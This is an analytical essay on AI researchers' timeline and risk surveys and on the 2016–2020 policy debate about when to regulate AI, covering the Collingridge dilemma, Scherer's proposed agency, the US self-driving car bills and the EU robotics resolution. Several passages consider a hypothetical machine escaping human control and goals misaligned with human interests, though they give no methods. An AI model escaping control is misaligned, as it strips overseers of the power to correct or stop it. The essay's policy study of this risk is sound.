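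Researchers who took their first degree in Asia reached a 50% chance after 30 years, and those who took it in North America after 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's date. Researchers' answers implied earlier dates when they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when they were asked for the chance by a given year, though the two questions are logically equivalent.

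### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of the researchers a different question, about when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. These researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, by 2138.

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. Instead, it was 77 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted himself, but random assignment should have made the two groups similar. Perhaps researchers think of separate chores when asked about "every task", and of whole jobs, including their own, when asked about "all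 occupations". Grace and colleagues also asked when an AI researcher's work would be automated, and the date by which respondents thought this had a 50% chance of happening was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region.

A politician could therefore have found expert support for almost any date. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's estimate that AI was 50 or 100 years from taking American jobs was, if anything, sooner than the researchers' estimate for all occupations. But the same researchers expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027 and shop assistants by 2031, which was soon enough that a Treasury secretary might want to pay attention.

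### What researchers thought of the danger

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

They were cool towards the more dramatic version of the existential argument. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the human level was 10%, and half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely wrong than right. (Another 21% thought it about even.)

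The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument that a highly advanced machine could be dangerous if its goals were not quite what people wanted. Of the respondents, 11% said this was not a real problem, 19% called it real but unimportant, and 70% called it at least moderately important. These answers suggest that the profession did not dismiss the danger as science fiction.

One result favours the "too early" side, though it gets less attention than the 5% figure. 63% of respondents said that working on Russell's problem at the time was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. Many researchers evidently thought the problem was important but not yet worth much of their time. Yet 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. These views are compatible because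 so little money went to safety research in 2016 that a person could want more of it and still rank it below most other work.

### Whether the worried were more likely to reply

Nearly four in five of the researchers contacted did not answer. A reader commenting on a later survey in the same series (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*) worried that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not bother to open a questionnaire about its future, and that they would have answered differently.

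Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection in their 2016 survey by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also looked up 399 people who had not replied. These people had been in the field longer than the respondents (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations, but neither trait was associated with different forecast dates. Such checks cannot detect differences of opinion unrelated to seniority or citations.

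The 2023 survey, which Grace defends at length in *FAQ*, allows a better test. She excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The rest had at most discussed the subject a few times, so worry about extinction can hardly have led them to respond. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something comparably permanent was still 5%. Nobody seems to have published the same test for the 2016 survey.

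At least half of those who answered the 2016 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the share among everyone contacted would be about 11%. That is a minority, but a larger one than "fanciful" suggests.

Another doubt is whether respondents meant 5% literally. Grace describes an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction risks nearly a million times lower when they had seen examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She reasonably replies that a researcher who thought the risk was tiny would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She also concedes that many people may have taken "extremely bad" to include outcomes short of extinction. The safest reading of the 5% is that the typical respondent would not rule out a catastrophe,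 and the figure is no use for calculating expected deaths.

### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, compares them with the earlier dates.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task |
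|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been right and nothing had surprised them, their forecast would have stayed at 2061, 37 years from the end of 2024. Instead, it had moved to 2042, 18 years away. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so part of that drop might reflect a different group of respondents. She used the same six venues in 2024, so the expansion doesn't explain that year's further drop of five years.

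The gap between tasks and occupations shrank, but in the 2024 answers the date for all occupations, 2098, was 56 years after the date for all tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey still could not fully explain the gap.

Researchers' concern grew as the forecast dates came nearer. The share who wanted more safety research rose from 48% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. The median estimate of the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. But researchers were divided in 2024 over which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

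The newest figures were already more than 18 months old when they were published, and the response rate had fallen to 10%. They probably also under-represent people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where Grace finds researchers to survey.

### How the forecasts of particular tasks turned out

In 2016, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about 32 narrower achievements. Between 24 and 52 researchers considered each one, and they expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. A forecast that gives an achievement an even chance by some year isn't wrong just because it happens earlier or later, but a pattern of misses in one direction suggests the forecasts were biased.

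| Task | Even chance by | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Early: language models did this by 2022 |
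| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Early: a program passed the usual human benchmark in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Early: language models did this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably done, more than 20 years early |
| Routinely produce publishable mathematics without help | 2059 | Partly done |

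*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey of machine-learning researchers, cites both the poker and Atari programs. The evidence for the Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate mathematics contest, is indirect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as concluding that leading models "meet or exceed human capabilities" in competition mathematics. In research mathematics, AI systems have answered questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That falls short of the earlier survey's description, which required machines to routinely choose theorems as well as prove them.

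The forecasts now look most doubtful for the job of AI researcher, which respondents gave an even chance of being automated by dates ranging from 2096 to 2140. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an assessment in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Two of the paper's other figures come from Anthropic's own description of its product. Choosing well between options is also only part of a researcher's work, but even so, 2096 no longer looks like a cautious estimate.

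In this selection, the dates researchers forecast were too late for language, code and mathematics, and too early for laundry. Researchers were poor judges of which tasks would turn out to be hard, even though this was their own field and some of the dates were less than ten years away.

### What a policymaker could have taken from them in 2017

A policymaker who read these surveys in July 2017 could reasonably have concluded that machines able to do everything were probably decades away. In Toby Walsh's survey that year, which covered robotics and AI more widely, one group of experts gave a 50% chance by 2061 and the other by 2065. That conclusion was still compatible with the 10% chance by 2025 that Grace and colleagues found. The White House had called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. This fits the researchers' answer about occupations (a 10% chance in 20 years) but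 is too confident given their answer about tasks.

The forecasts were already visibly unreliable in 2017, before the later forecasts and the language models appeared. Changing the wording of the question moved the date by 77 years, and answers differed by 44 years depending on where respondents had studied. A careful official would have taken 2061 as a sign that researchers did not know the date, and avoided any plan that depended on having 45 years.

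The same official could not have cited researchers as a group to support the view that the danger was imaginary or the view that it was urgent. He also could not have cited them on whether to regulate, because neither Etzioni nor Grace and colleagues had asked. Researchers had given clearer guidance on matters closer to a governor's job. They thought there was an even chance that machines would drive trucks better than people by 2027, which left a state ten years to think about road safety and the drivers' next jobs.

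## The argument about when to regulate

Researchers' forecasts could not settle whether to regulate AI at once or later, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. People who said "too early" in 2017 seldom gave their reasoning in full. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A rule does more good than harm only if the people who write it know what harm they are trying to prevent.
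2. Nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause.
3. People who wait will know more, and will still be able to act in time.
4. Nobody should therefore regulate AI yet.

The conclusion that it was too early to regulate AI follows only if there will still be time to act later, a claim most speakers left out. If waiting means losing the chance, a rule written in partial ignorance may be better than no rule. Musk denied that there would be time, Delaney was confident that there would be, and Ducey did not discuss it.

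Other people also thought it was too early to regulate, but for different reasons. They argued that no law could define AI, that early rules would preserve early mistakes, or that rules would delay useful products and drive research abroad.

### Unknown harms

Ignorance about AI was a reasonable concern. Five weeks before Ducey spoke, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) mentioned AI alongside nuclear fission and genetic engineering, and warned that new technologies are by definition "full of surprises". Programs that learn are especially hard to predict. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the example of C-Path, a program that studied images of breast cancer and found that the supportive tissue around a tumour predicted patients' prospects better than the cancer cells themselves. This contradicted prevailing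 medical opinion. Developers want programs to make such unexpected findings, but if even they can't predict what a learning program will do after release, a state governor has little chance of writing a rule for it.

But the same unpredictability makes harm harder to remedy afterwards. Without regulation in advance, people injured by AI have to sue, and Scherer pointed out that a developer could blame whatever the machine had learned since the sale. If a court accepted this defence, the victim might receive no compensation.

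Lawmakers can also deal with a harm without knowing what it will be. Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new federal agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but anyone harmed by one could recover full damages from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated it, without proving negligence. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence. The scheme would give developers a strong reason to look for dangers that no legislator had thought of.

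This answer works better for accidents than for catastrophes. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction. The agency's staff would also have to judge whether a system's goals matched human interests, which researchers in 2016 did not know how to test. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, thought it unsurprising that both the United States and the European Union had turned to risk regulation, since AI fits badly into a system of liability.

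### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British academic at the University of Aston, published *The Social Control of Technology*, which explains the drawback of waiting for better knowledge. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but has become hard to change by the time they are plain. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* describes this as a trade-off between knowing what a technology does and being able to influence its course.

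Both sides of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only once companies have built it into products, sold them widely and made them part of economic and social life. We will know what driverless lorries do to road deaths and employment only when many are in use, and by then haulage firms will have paid for them and the drivers will have left. At the governors' meeting, Ducey questioned regulating before the effects were known, and Musk warned that waiting until then would be too late.

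Collingridge advised keeping alternatives open and preferring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little expense. Whether this test favours regulating or waiting depends on which mistake would be easier to reverse. A company can quickly withdraw a faulty translation app, so it makes sense to let people try such things. A legislature can repeal a needless reporting duty, though this may take years. But nobody could recall a machine that had escaped human control. The test therefore supports leaving most AI products of 2017 unregulated while taking early precautions against loss of control, the danger Musk thought mattered most.

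The Collingridge dilemma describes a tendency, and governments do sometimes change an established technology. They took lead out of petrol, for example, but only after decades of exposure. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling critically reviewed Collingridge's work and connected it with questions about who is accountable for an innovation and what part experts and the public should play. Those questions matter for AI too, because the people who know enough to tell when action is needed can be employees of the companies concerned.

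### Whether a law can define AI

A law on AI has to define what it covers, and Scherer showed how difficult that is. The field's leading textbook gives eight definitions. Many researchers define AI as machines that pursue goals, but even a simple stamping machine has a goal, in that anyone can say what it is for. A law covering programs that "act rationally" would include chess programs, which endanger nobody, and might miss a program that is dangerous because it behaves irrationally. People's idea of intelligence also changes. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Playing chess, for example, seemed to require intelligence until a computer beat the world's best player in 1997.

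In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) argued for restraint because AI is hard to define. They saw little sense in discussing how to regulate it until policymakers had worked out what it is. An overly broad law could apply rules meant for experimental medicine to harmless social media features.

Scherer agreed that AI was hard to define but drew a different conclusion. Courts and legislatures deal with imprecise terms all the time, and nearly every legal definition covers slightly too much or too little. He would have left the definition to the agency's specialists and made them review it periodically. He would also have required the legislature to approve each version, because the definition determines how much power the agency has.

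Lawmakers can also regulate something easier to measure. Scherer suggested that the rules for testing new systems might exclude computers connected to a network, robots that can handle objects, and systems above a certain level of computing power. An inspector can check all of these without deciding what intelligence is. But they are crude signs of danger, and a cleverly designed program on a small computer would fall below the limit on computing power.

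The difficulty of defining AI may be a reason to write rules for particular uses, or to have no rules at all, but it is not a reason to adopt the same rules ten years later. If nobody could define AI in 2017 because the concept is vague, it would be just as vague in 2027. The vagueness evidently did not deter policymakers. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) reported in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology as well as its applications.

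### Early mistakes that last

Someone who accepts a rough definition may still fear being stuck with a bad rule. Thierer and colleagues relied on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that regulators who try to anticipate dangers often guess wrong and compensate by forbidding too much. Musk had made a similar complaint when he told the governors that regulations are immortal.

This argument is unusually strong for AI. Scherer noted that the dominant approach to AI research had changed repeatedly in six decades, so an agency staffed with experts on current systems might struggle to judge later ones. Legislatures also tend to fix an agency's powers and procedures when they create it. A rule written in 2017 for programs like DeepStack, each built for a single game, could easily have been useless for regulating the language models that followed.

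The usual reply is that rules can be made easy to change. A legislature can give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the legislature renews it. Scherer wanted his proposed agency to be able to change its testing rules immediately, then take public comments and vote on whether to keep the change. These measures help, but companies that have spent money to meet a rule may lobby to keep it, particularly if it hinders new competitors.

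Waiting also preserves mistakes. Scherer wanted regulation, but one clause of his own bill illustrates this Collingridge dilemma. To avoid upsetting existing businesses, he would have presumed any program exempt if it had been in commercial use a year before the law passed. The agency could still review old systems that might endanger the public, but the longer Congress waited, the more systems would start with an exemption.

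### Delayed benefits and work that moves abroad

The fullest case for leaving AI alone came out on 17 August 2017, a month after the governors met. Thierer and colleagues at the Mercatus Center recommended "permissionless innovation". Developers would not need approval in advance, and anyone who wanted to restrict them would have to make a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. Otherwise "innovation should be allowed to continue unabated", and government could deal with problems if they arose. They thought people mostly learn to make a technology safe by using it and correcting their errors, which they cannot do if a rule prevents its use.

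Opponents of early regulation also tried to estimate the harm that delay would cause. In 2016, Thierer and a colleague estimated that if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5%, another 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years. A 25% delay would lead to 112,400 additional deaths over 40 years. O'Sullivan's *Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI* made a similar argument about lost economic benefits, citing projections in the trillions.

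These estimates are a fair reminder that waiting for safety can kill people. They also assume that self-driving cars will be much safer than human drivers when they arrive, which is the main question. They would count a safety test that held back an unsafe car for a year as a delay, even if the test prevented crashes.

Thierer and colleagues' main historical evidence was the internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration let companies lead and kept rules light, while the European Union restricted the use of personal data. By 2015, 11 of the world's 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU. But the other nine were in China, Japan and South Korea, and China's government controlled its internet far more tightly than any European country did. Thierer and colleagues themselves reported a growing consensus that much of the gap between America and Europe was cultural.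 The comparison is weak evidence that light rules caused America's lead over Europe, and it does not address harms that could not be repaired later.

The fear that strict rules would send research abroad has a firmer basis. AI research in 2016 needed little visible equipment, so, unlike a nuclear plant, it could move. Scherer found that on one day in April 2015, nine people changed the code of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and those who gave a location were in four countries. He expected many firms would move work offshore if rules at home became too intrusive.

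Scherer did not think this made regulation hopeless. The most advanced work was moving to large, visible companies such as Google, which had paid $500 million for DeepMind. If progress turned out to need enormous computing power, perhaps only governments and big corporations would be able to build the strongest systems for many years. A country can also set conditions for what companies sell there, wherever they wrote the code. That works for cars and medical software, but it would do nothing about a dangerous experiment in a foreign laboratory. The only real remedy for that is an agreement between countries. Scherer considered such a treaty a remote prospect unless countries first had their own rules or came to agree that AI threatened the whole world.

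### Regulatory lag and irreversible harm

The case for acting early starts from *regulatory lag*, the time between deciding that rules are needed and the rules taking effect. To make or change a rule, a US federal agency must prepare an analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comments. Scherer warned that by the time a rule took effect, the product might already have done its damage or become obsolete. Courts are no quicker, because a lawsuit can begin only after somebody suffers harm, and courts in different states may take years to agree on what the law is.

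The lag can be much shorter after a scandal. Writing about the Morning Consult poll in April 2017, Scherer recalled how suddenly the United States had regulated its car industry after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and told AI companies that one book or news story could bring sudden regulation to their industry too. This only partly supports the case for waiting, because cars had been killing Americans for more than half a century before the book came out in 1965. The country could learn slowly because each crash killed only a few people, and everyone else survived to demand better cars.

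If a machine could escape control permanently, and could become capable of doing so faster than a government can make rules, then a government that waits for proof will act too late and have no second chance. This argument does not require the disaster to be likely, only that it be possible, enormous and too fast for regulators to prevent.

The argument for regulating AI early is flawed because the same reasoning can justify rules against any disaster that somebody can imagine. A campaigner could demand limits on brain implants in case they let one person control everybody else. Another could demand that governments never slow AI down, in case a delay stops anyone from inventing the cure for a future plague. Both disasters are possible, enormous and irreversible, and a person who took every such argument seriously would end up with contradictory instructions.

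Advocates of early rules therefore need to show more than that a danger is possible. They could, for example, point to a mechanism that experts have examined and found plausible. The argument about uncontrollable AI had at least that much support by 2017, since most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed took the problem behind it seriously. This support distinguishes the danger from a pure invention, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how likely the danger is.

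In a footnote, Thierer and colleagues accepted that stricter rules may be appropriate when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This exception excludes the brain implants, but it probably also excludes every danger for which early action would matter most, because once a catastrophe is immediate, it is too late to begin a regulatory process that takes years.

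### A worked example

A hypothetical example with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule costs 10 units for every year it is in force, and we count costs and benefits over 20 years. Each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does damage D, in the same units. A rule written now would have a 30% chance of preventing the disaster, because regulators know so little. After five years of learning, they could write one with an 80% chance of preventing it.

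The early rule is in force for all 20 years. On average it prevents damage of 20 × 0.01 × 0.3 × D, or 0.06D, and it costs 200. The later rule is in force for 15 years. It prevents 15 × 0.01 × 0.8 × D, or 0.12D, and costs 150. Waiting prevents twice as much damage for less money, so it is the better choice however large the disaster is, and Ducey would have been right.

Now suppose that after the five-year wait, the rule takes another ten years to come into effect. It is then in force for only five years, prevents 0.04D and costs 50. Acting now is better if 0.06D − 200 is more than 0.04D − 50, that is, if D is more than 7,500, or 750 times the yearly cost of the rule.

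| Choice | Damage prevented minus cost of the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule now, never revised | 0.06D − 200 |
| Wait five years, no lag | 0.12D − 150 |
| Wait five years, then a ten-year lag | 0.04D − 50 |
| Rule now, improved after five years | 0.135D − 200 |

With these numbers, waiting is better for a disaster of any size unless the lag is longer than seven and a half years. Acting now is better only if the lag is also longer for rules proposed later. If a rule proposed today would also take ten years, acting now prevents only 0.03D and costs 100, and waiting is again better for every D. A supporter of early rules therefore has to explain why delay makes the process slower. Collingridge would say that the industry has grown in the meantime and has more to defend.

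The last row of the table describes an early rule that legislators replace with the better version after five years. It has a 0.3 chance of preventing the disaster during the first five years and a 0.8 chance during the other 15. This is better than waiting with no lag once D exceeds about 3,300, and better than waiting with a ten-year lag once D exceeds about 1,600. If the revision took ten years to come into effect, the result would fall to 0.085D − 200, which is still better than the delayed rule when D is above about 3,300. So a person who expects bad rules to last forever should be much more reluctant to act early than one who expects legislators to correct them.

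The example assumes that people learn as much in five years under a rule as they would without one, which leaves out one of Thierer and colleagues' objections. It also takes the 1% yearly chance of disaster as given, which nobody arguing about AI in 2017 could do. With a ten-year lag, acting now is better than waiting only if the yearly chance multiplied by the damage, D, exceeds 75. If the chance is one in a million, D must exceed 75 million. Anybody can reach that figure by imagining a large enough disaster, so a calculation like this cannot replace evidence about how likely the disaster is.

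### Finding out first

A government can start by collecting information instead of writing a full set of rules. This was to be the first task of the agency Musk proposed. Such an agency might require companies to report their most powerful systems, the results of safety tests, and any accidents or near misses. It could publish what it learned and suggest standards without approving or banning anything. Scherer regarded this as one of the most useful things an agency can do with a new technology. His own bill would have required companies that wanted a certificate for a system to hand over its complete source code and a record of how it had behaved in tests.

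This is a good answer to Ducey's complaint that nobody knew what they were dealing with, since the agency's purpose would be to find out. It also partly answers his question about what Musk wanted "beyond slow down", because a company can understand and obey a rule to report specific facts by a set date.

An agency might also shorten the lag. Suppose, in the invented example, that it costs 1 unit a year during the five-year wait, and that its staff and records cut the lag afterwards from ten years to five. The eventual rule is in force for ten years, and the result is 0.08D − 105. That is better than the unrevised early rule for a disaster of any size, and better than simply waiting if D exceeds about 1,400. An agency with trained staff and a working definition of AI would plausibly write rules faster than one that Congress had yet to create, though nobody in 2017 could show that it would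 save five years.

Thierer and colleagues objected even to this. They wrote that regulators should have a "full understanding" of the technologies they regulate, and recommended "regulatory humility", a phrase they took from a member of the Federal Trade Commission. But they did not want officials to have the power to inspect companies' programs, fearing that "possibly uninformed commissars" would delay unfinished work. They also argued that reading the code of a program that learns may reveal little about what it will do, and that companies might come to control the agency meant to watch them. They preferred to rely on voluntary codes of conduct and to encourage companies to share more.

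Some of those criticisms are sound. An agency that could read the code but not test the system would learn less than it hoped, and Scherer admitted that the few people able to judge a new technology can usually earn more in industry. But it is hard to justify telling officials to understand AI fully before they regulate it while denying them any power to inspect it. Voluntary sharing is least dependable when it matters most, because a company that finds something alarming in its own system while racing a competitor has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

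Collecting information would not have fully satisfied Ducey. Requiring companies to file reports is a form of regulation, and somebody has to decide which companies must file. More importantly, an agency can learn more about AI and still not know "exactly" what it is dealing with, which was Ducey's standard. Musk did not say how much the agency would need to know before it began to write rules. Without an agreed trigger, it could easily have kept collecting information and never written any.

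Ducey could have raised a more practical objection from Scherer, who argued that AI research can move elsewhere so easily that a single state could regulate only a small fraction of it, and that the rules would have to be national. Musk would therefore need to ask Congress for an agency with insight into the work of Google and Facebook.

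## Official reports, bills and negotiations, 2016 to 2020

Neither Congress, the European Union nor Britain created such an agency or passed general AI regulation between 2016 and 2020. But American, EU and British officials wrote a good deal about when to regulate, and a text that a committee has worked on for months is better evidence of policy than an off-the-cuff answer at a governors' meeting. Phrases such as "at this time" and "premature" are common in these texts, though the reasons for them differ. Some of the governments that used them were writing detailed rules for particular machines at the same time.

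### The White House report of October 2016

Nine months before Ducey spoke, the Obama White House had published a similar view. Its science office invited public comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161 responses. The National Science and Technology Council then reported a "general consensus" among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice was "inadvisable at this time". Ducey's reason was that nobody knew what they were dealing with, whereas the commenters, as officials summarised their responses, thought existing rules were good enough and agencies could adapt them, for example by updating car-safety regulation for self-driving cars.

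The commenters may not have agreed as much as officials claimed. A paper from the Mercatus Center, which favoured leaving developers alone, criticised many commenters for requesting precautionary measures, more often from fear of discrimination and inequality than of lost jobs. Both accounts can be true, since somebody who wants strict rules for software that ranks job applicants may still oppose a law on AI research. Officials did not report how many commenters held each view. Readers could count for themselves, since the comments are public in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but the count would cover only people who chose to write in.

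The officials judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified, a reason that had little to do with timing. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones.

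This argument works for measures that are useful whether or not the fears are justified, such as safety research, but not for those that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as a compulsory pause or a register of the most powerful systems. The officials had considered only the first kind, which is why they could say that both groups would want the same policies.

The report advised against broad regulation, but it still pleased the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the organisations most worried about existential risk. MIRI, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable machines under control, had sent in comments of its own. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in long-term research.

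The same administration regulated early when the technology was a specific machine, the small commercial drone. A Federal Aviation Administration rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 limited flights to daylight and to 400 feet, required a licensed operator who could see the drone, and banned flying over people. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the agency planned to relax these limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely. Ducey wanted to learn before regulating, whereas the aviation officials started with a strict rule and learned from the flights it allowed. Companies that wanted to deliver parcels across a city had to wait, and the approach depended on the agency being able to loosen its own rules without going back to Congress.

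### The self-driving car bills

On 6 September 2017, less than two months after the governors' meeting, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act (Congressional Record, 2017). It was the first national bill on self-driving cars to pass either chamber. *House Report 115-294* (U.S. House of Representatives) lists sections on updated safety standards, cybersecurity and information for buyers. The bill's sponsors evidently did not think it was too early to legislate, although much of the bill removed rules.

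Federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, but a manufacturer could already apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to the law firm Steptoe, the House bill would have raised this limit to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. It would also have given the federal government sole control over the design, construction and performance of self-driving cars, leaving the states with matters such as licensing and insurance. The bill did not cover large lorries or buses.

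The Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017) explains that the House bill would have given the Department of Transportation 24 months to finish a rule requiring developers to certify how they had assessed safety. In the meantime, developers would have sent the government a letter. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, would instead have asked developers for a safety report within 90 days.

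Senator John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who sponsored the Senate bill with the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, presented it as a way to keep up with the technology. His *Thune Introduces Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2017) calls the bill's contents "common sense changes in law". A coalition of 65 consumer and street-safety groups objected that Congress would override state and local safety rules before any federal ones existed to replace them, according to Streetsblog USA's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law* (2018).

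The gap the groups had found was real but smaller than they implied, because federal officials could still recall any car that posed an unreasonable risk. Nobody in this dispute needed to argue that it was too early to regulate, because the bills would have barred the states from regulating and given the federal government two years to decide what to require.

A Senate committee unanimously approved AV START, a bill on self-driving cars, on 4 October 2017, but the bill then stalled. Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) blames a late campaign by trial lawyers and other interests. In March 2018 five Democratic senators, including Ed Markey and Dianne Feinstein, published a letter opposing the bill over safety, security and the loss of state powers. The full Senate never voted on the bill. The United States still had no national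 law on self-driving cars at the end of 2020 because members of Congress wanted one but could not agree on it, not because they had decided to wait.

### Acting by study

Markey was also one of the five legislators behind the FUTURE of AI Act, the December 2017 bill that Delaney, Olson and Cantwell supported. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee of 19 voting members from universities, industry, civil society and trade unions. The committee would have had 540 days to report on matters including jobs, bias, privacy and whether the law dealt properly with harm done by AI. The bill also defined "general" and "narrow" AI separately, which shows that its drafters were at least thinking about machines like the ones Musk feared.

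A committee with a deadline would have partly answered Ducey, but the bill never advanced past introduction. Congress created a commission on AI and national security in August 2018, but did not order a general advisory committee until it passed a defence law in January 2021. One reason given for not regulating AI in 2017 was that officials had not studied it, yet Congress went three years without appointing a general committee to do so.

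In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca proposed a bill about the software that city agencies used to make decisions, such as which school a child attends. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code and let members of the public test it with their own data. City officials testified that this would create security problems, and the bill also raised worries about companies' trade secrets. The council dropped both requirements and in December passed a law that set up a task force to recommend what the city should do.

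The task force needed to know which systems the city used, but the law did not oblige agencies to tell it everything. In 2019 some members complained publicly that the city had not given them a list. The task force's report, published that November, recommended a central office to oversee the city's algorithms but could describe few of them in any detail. New York's experience suggests that people studying a technology before it is regulated may not get the facts unless the law compels somebody to provide them, as Vacca's first draft would have done. Supporters of studying first tend to assume that the facts will be available.

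### From ignorance to competition

Donald Trump's administration set out its policy at a White House summit on AI for American industry on 10 May 2018, to which it invited more than 100 executives, researchers and officials. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, told them that the administration was not in the business of conquering "imaginary beasts". He said that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off.

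The comparison suits a machine that does not exist yet, but much of AI was already in use by 2018. It was choosing what people read online and helping judges decide whom to release before trial. Kratsios may have meant only superintelligent AI by "beasts". If so, he was closer to Olson, who denied that there was a danger, than to Ducey, who had said he did not know.

Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019 directed federal agencies to put more effort into AI research. It also gave the White House budget office 180 days to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI in the private sector so as to reduce barriers to its use while protecting privacy and civil liberties. Regulatory lag evidently affected even this guidance, which was meant to limit regulation. The budget office published a draft in January 2020 and the final version on 17 November 2020, more than 15 months late and two weeks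 after Trump had lost the election.

The 2020 guidance contained ten principles, and several of them, such as fairness, safety and disclosure, could support a new rule. But it also directed agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper" AI innovation and any precautionary approach that would hold AI to an "impossibly high standard". Before regulating, an agency had to consider whether existing law was enough and whether a pilot scheme or a voluntary standard would do instead.

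The officials worried that rules would make the country lose its lead, a concern that would not lapse with time. They did not tell agencies to wait until they understood AI better. They also left out "general" AI, meaning machines as capable as people in every area, as too theoretical, so the guidance gave agencies no instructions on the danger Musk had described.

### Europe: a request, a refusal and a reply from the Lords

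Five months before the governors met, European politicians had asked for roughly what Ducey thought premature. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, had drafted it. The members asked the Commission to propose a directive, looking 10 to 15 years ahead, on who pays when a robot causes harm. They suggested compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. In an annex, they asked designers to include kill switches, an idea Etzioni also supported that September.

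The members knew that the technology was unfinished and gave that as a reason to begin. Most press coverage was about one of their longer-term suggestions, that the most sophisticated robots might be given the legal status of "electronic persons" who could be held responsible for damage.

A less famous passage in the resolution, which described a smart robot as having at least some physical form, is better evidence for the "too early" side. That description fitted the delivery robots and surgical machines of 2017, but it would have excluded Musk's hypothetical share-trading program and every chatbot since. A directive that copied it would have needed rewriting within a few years.

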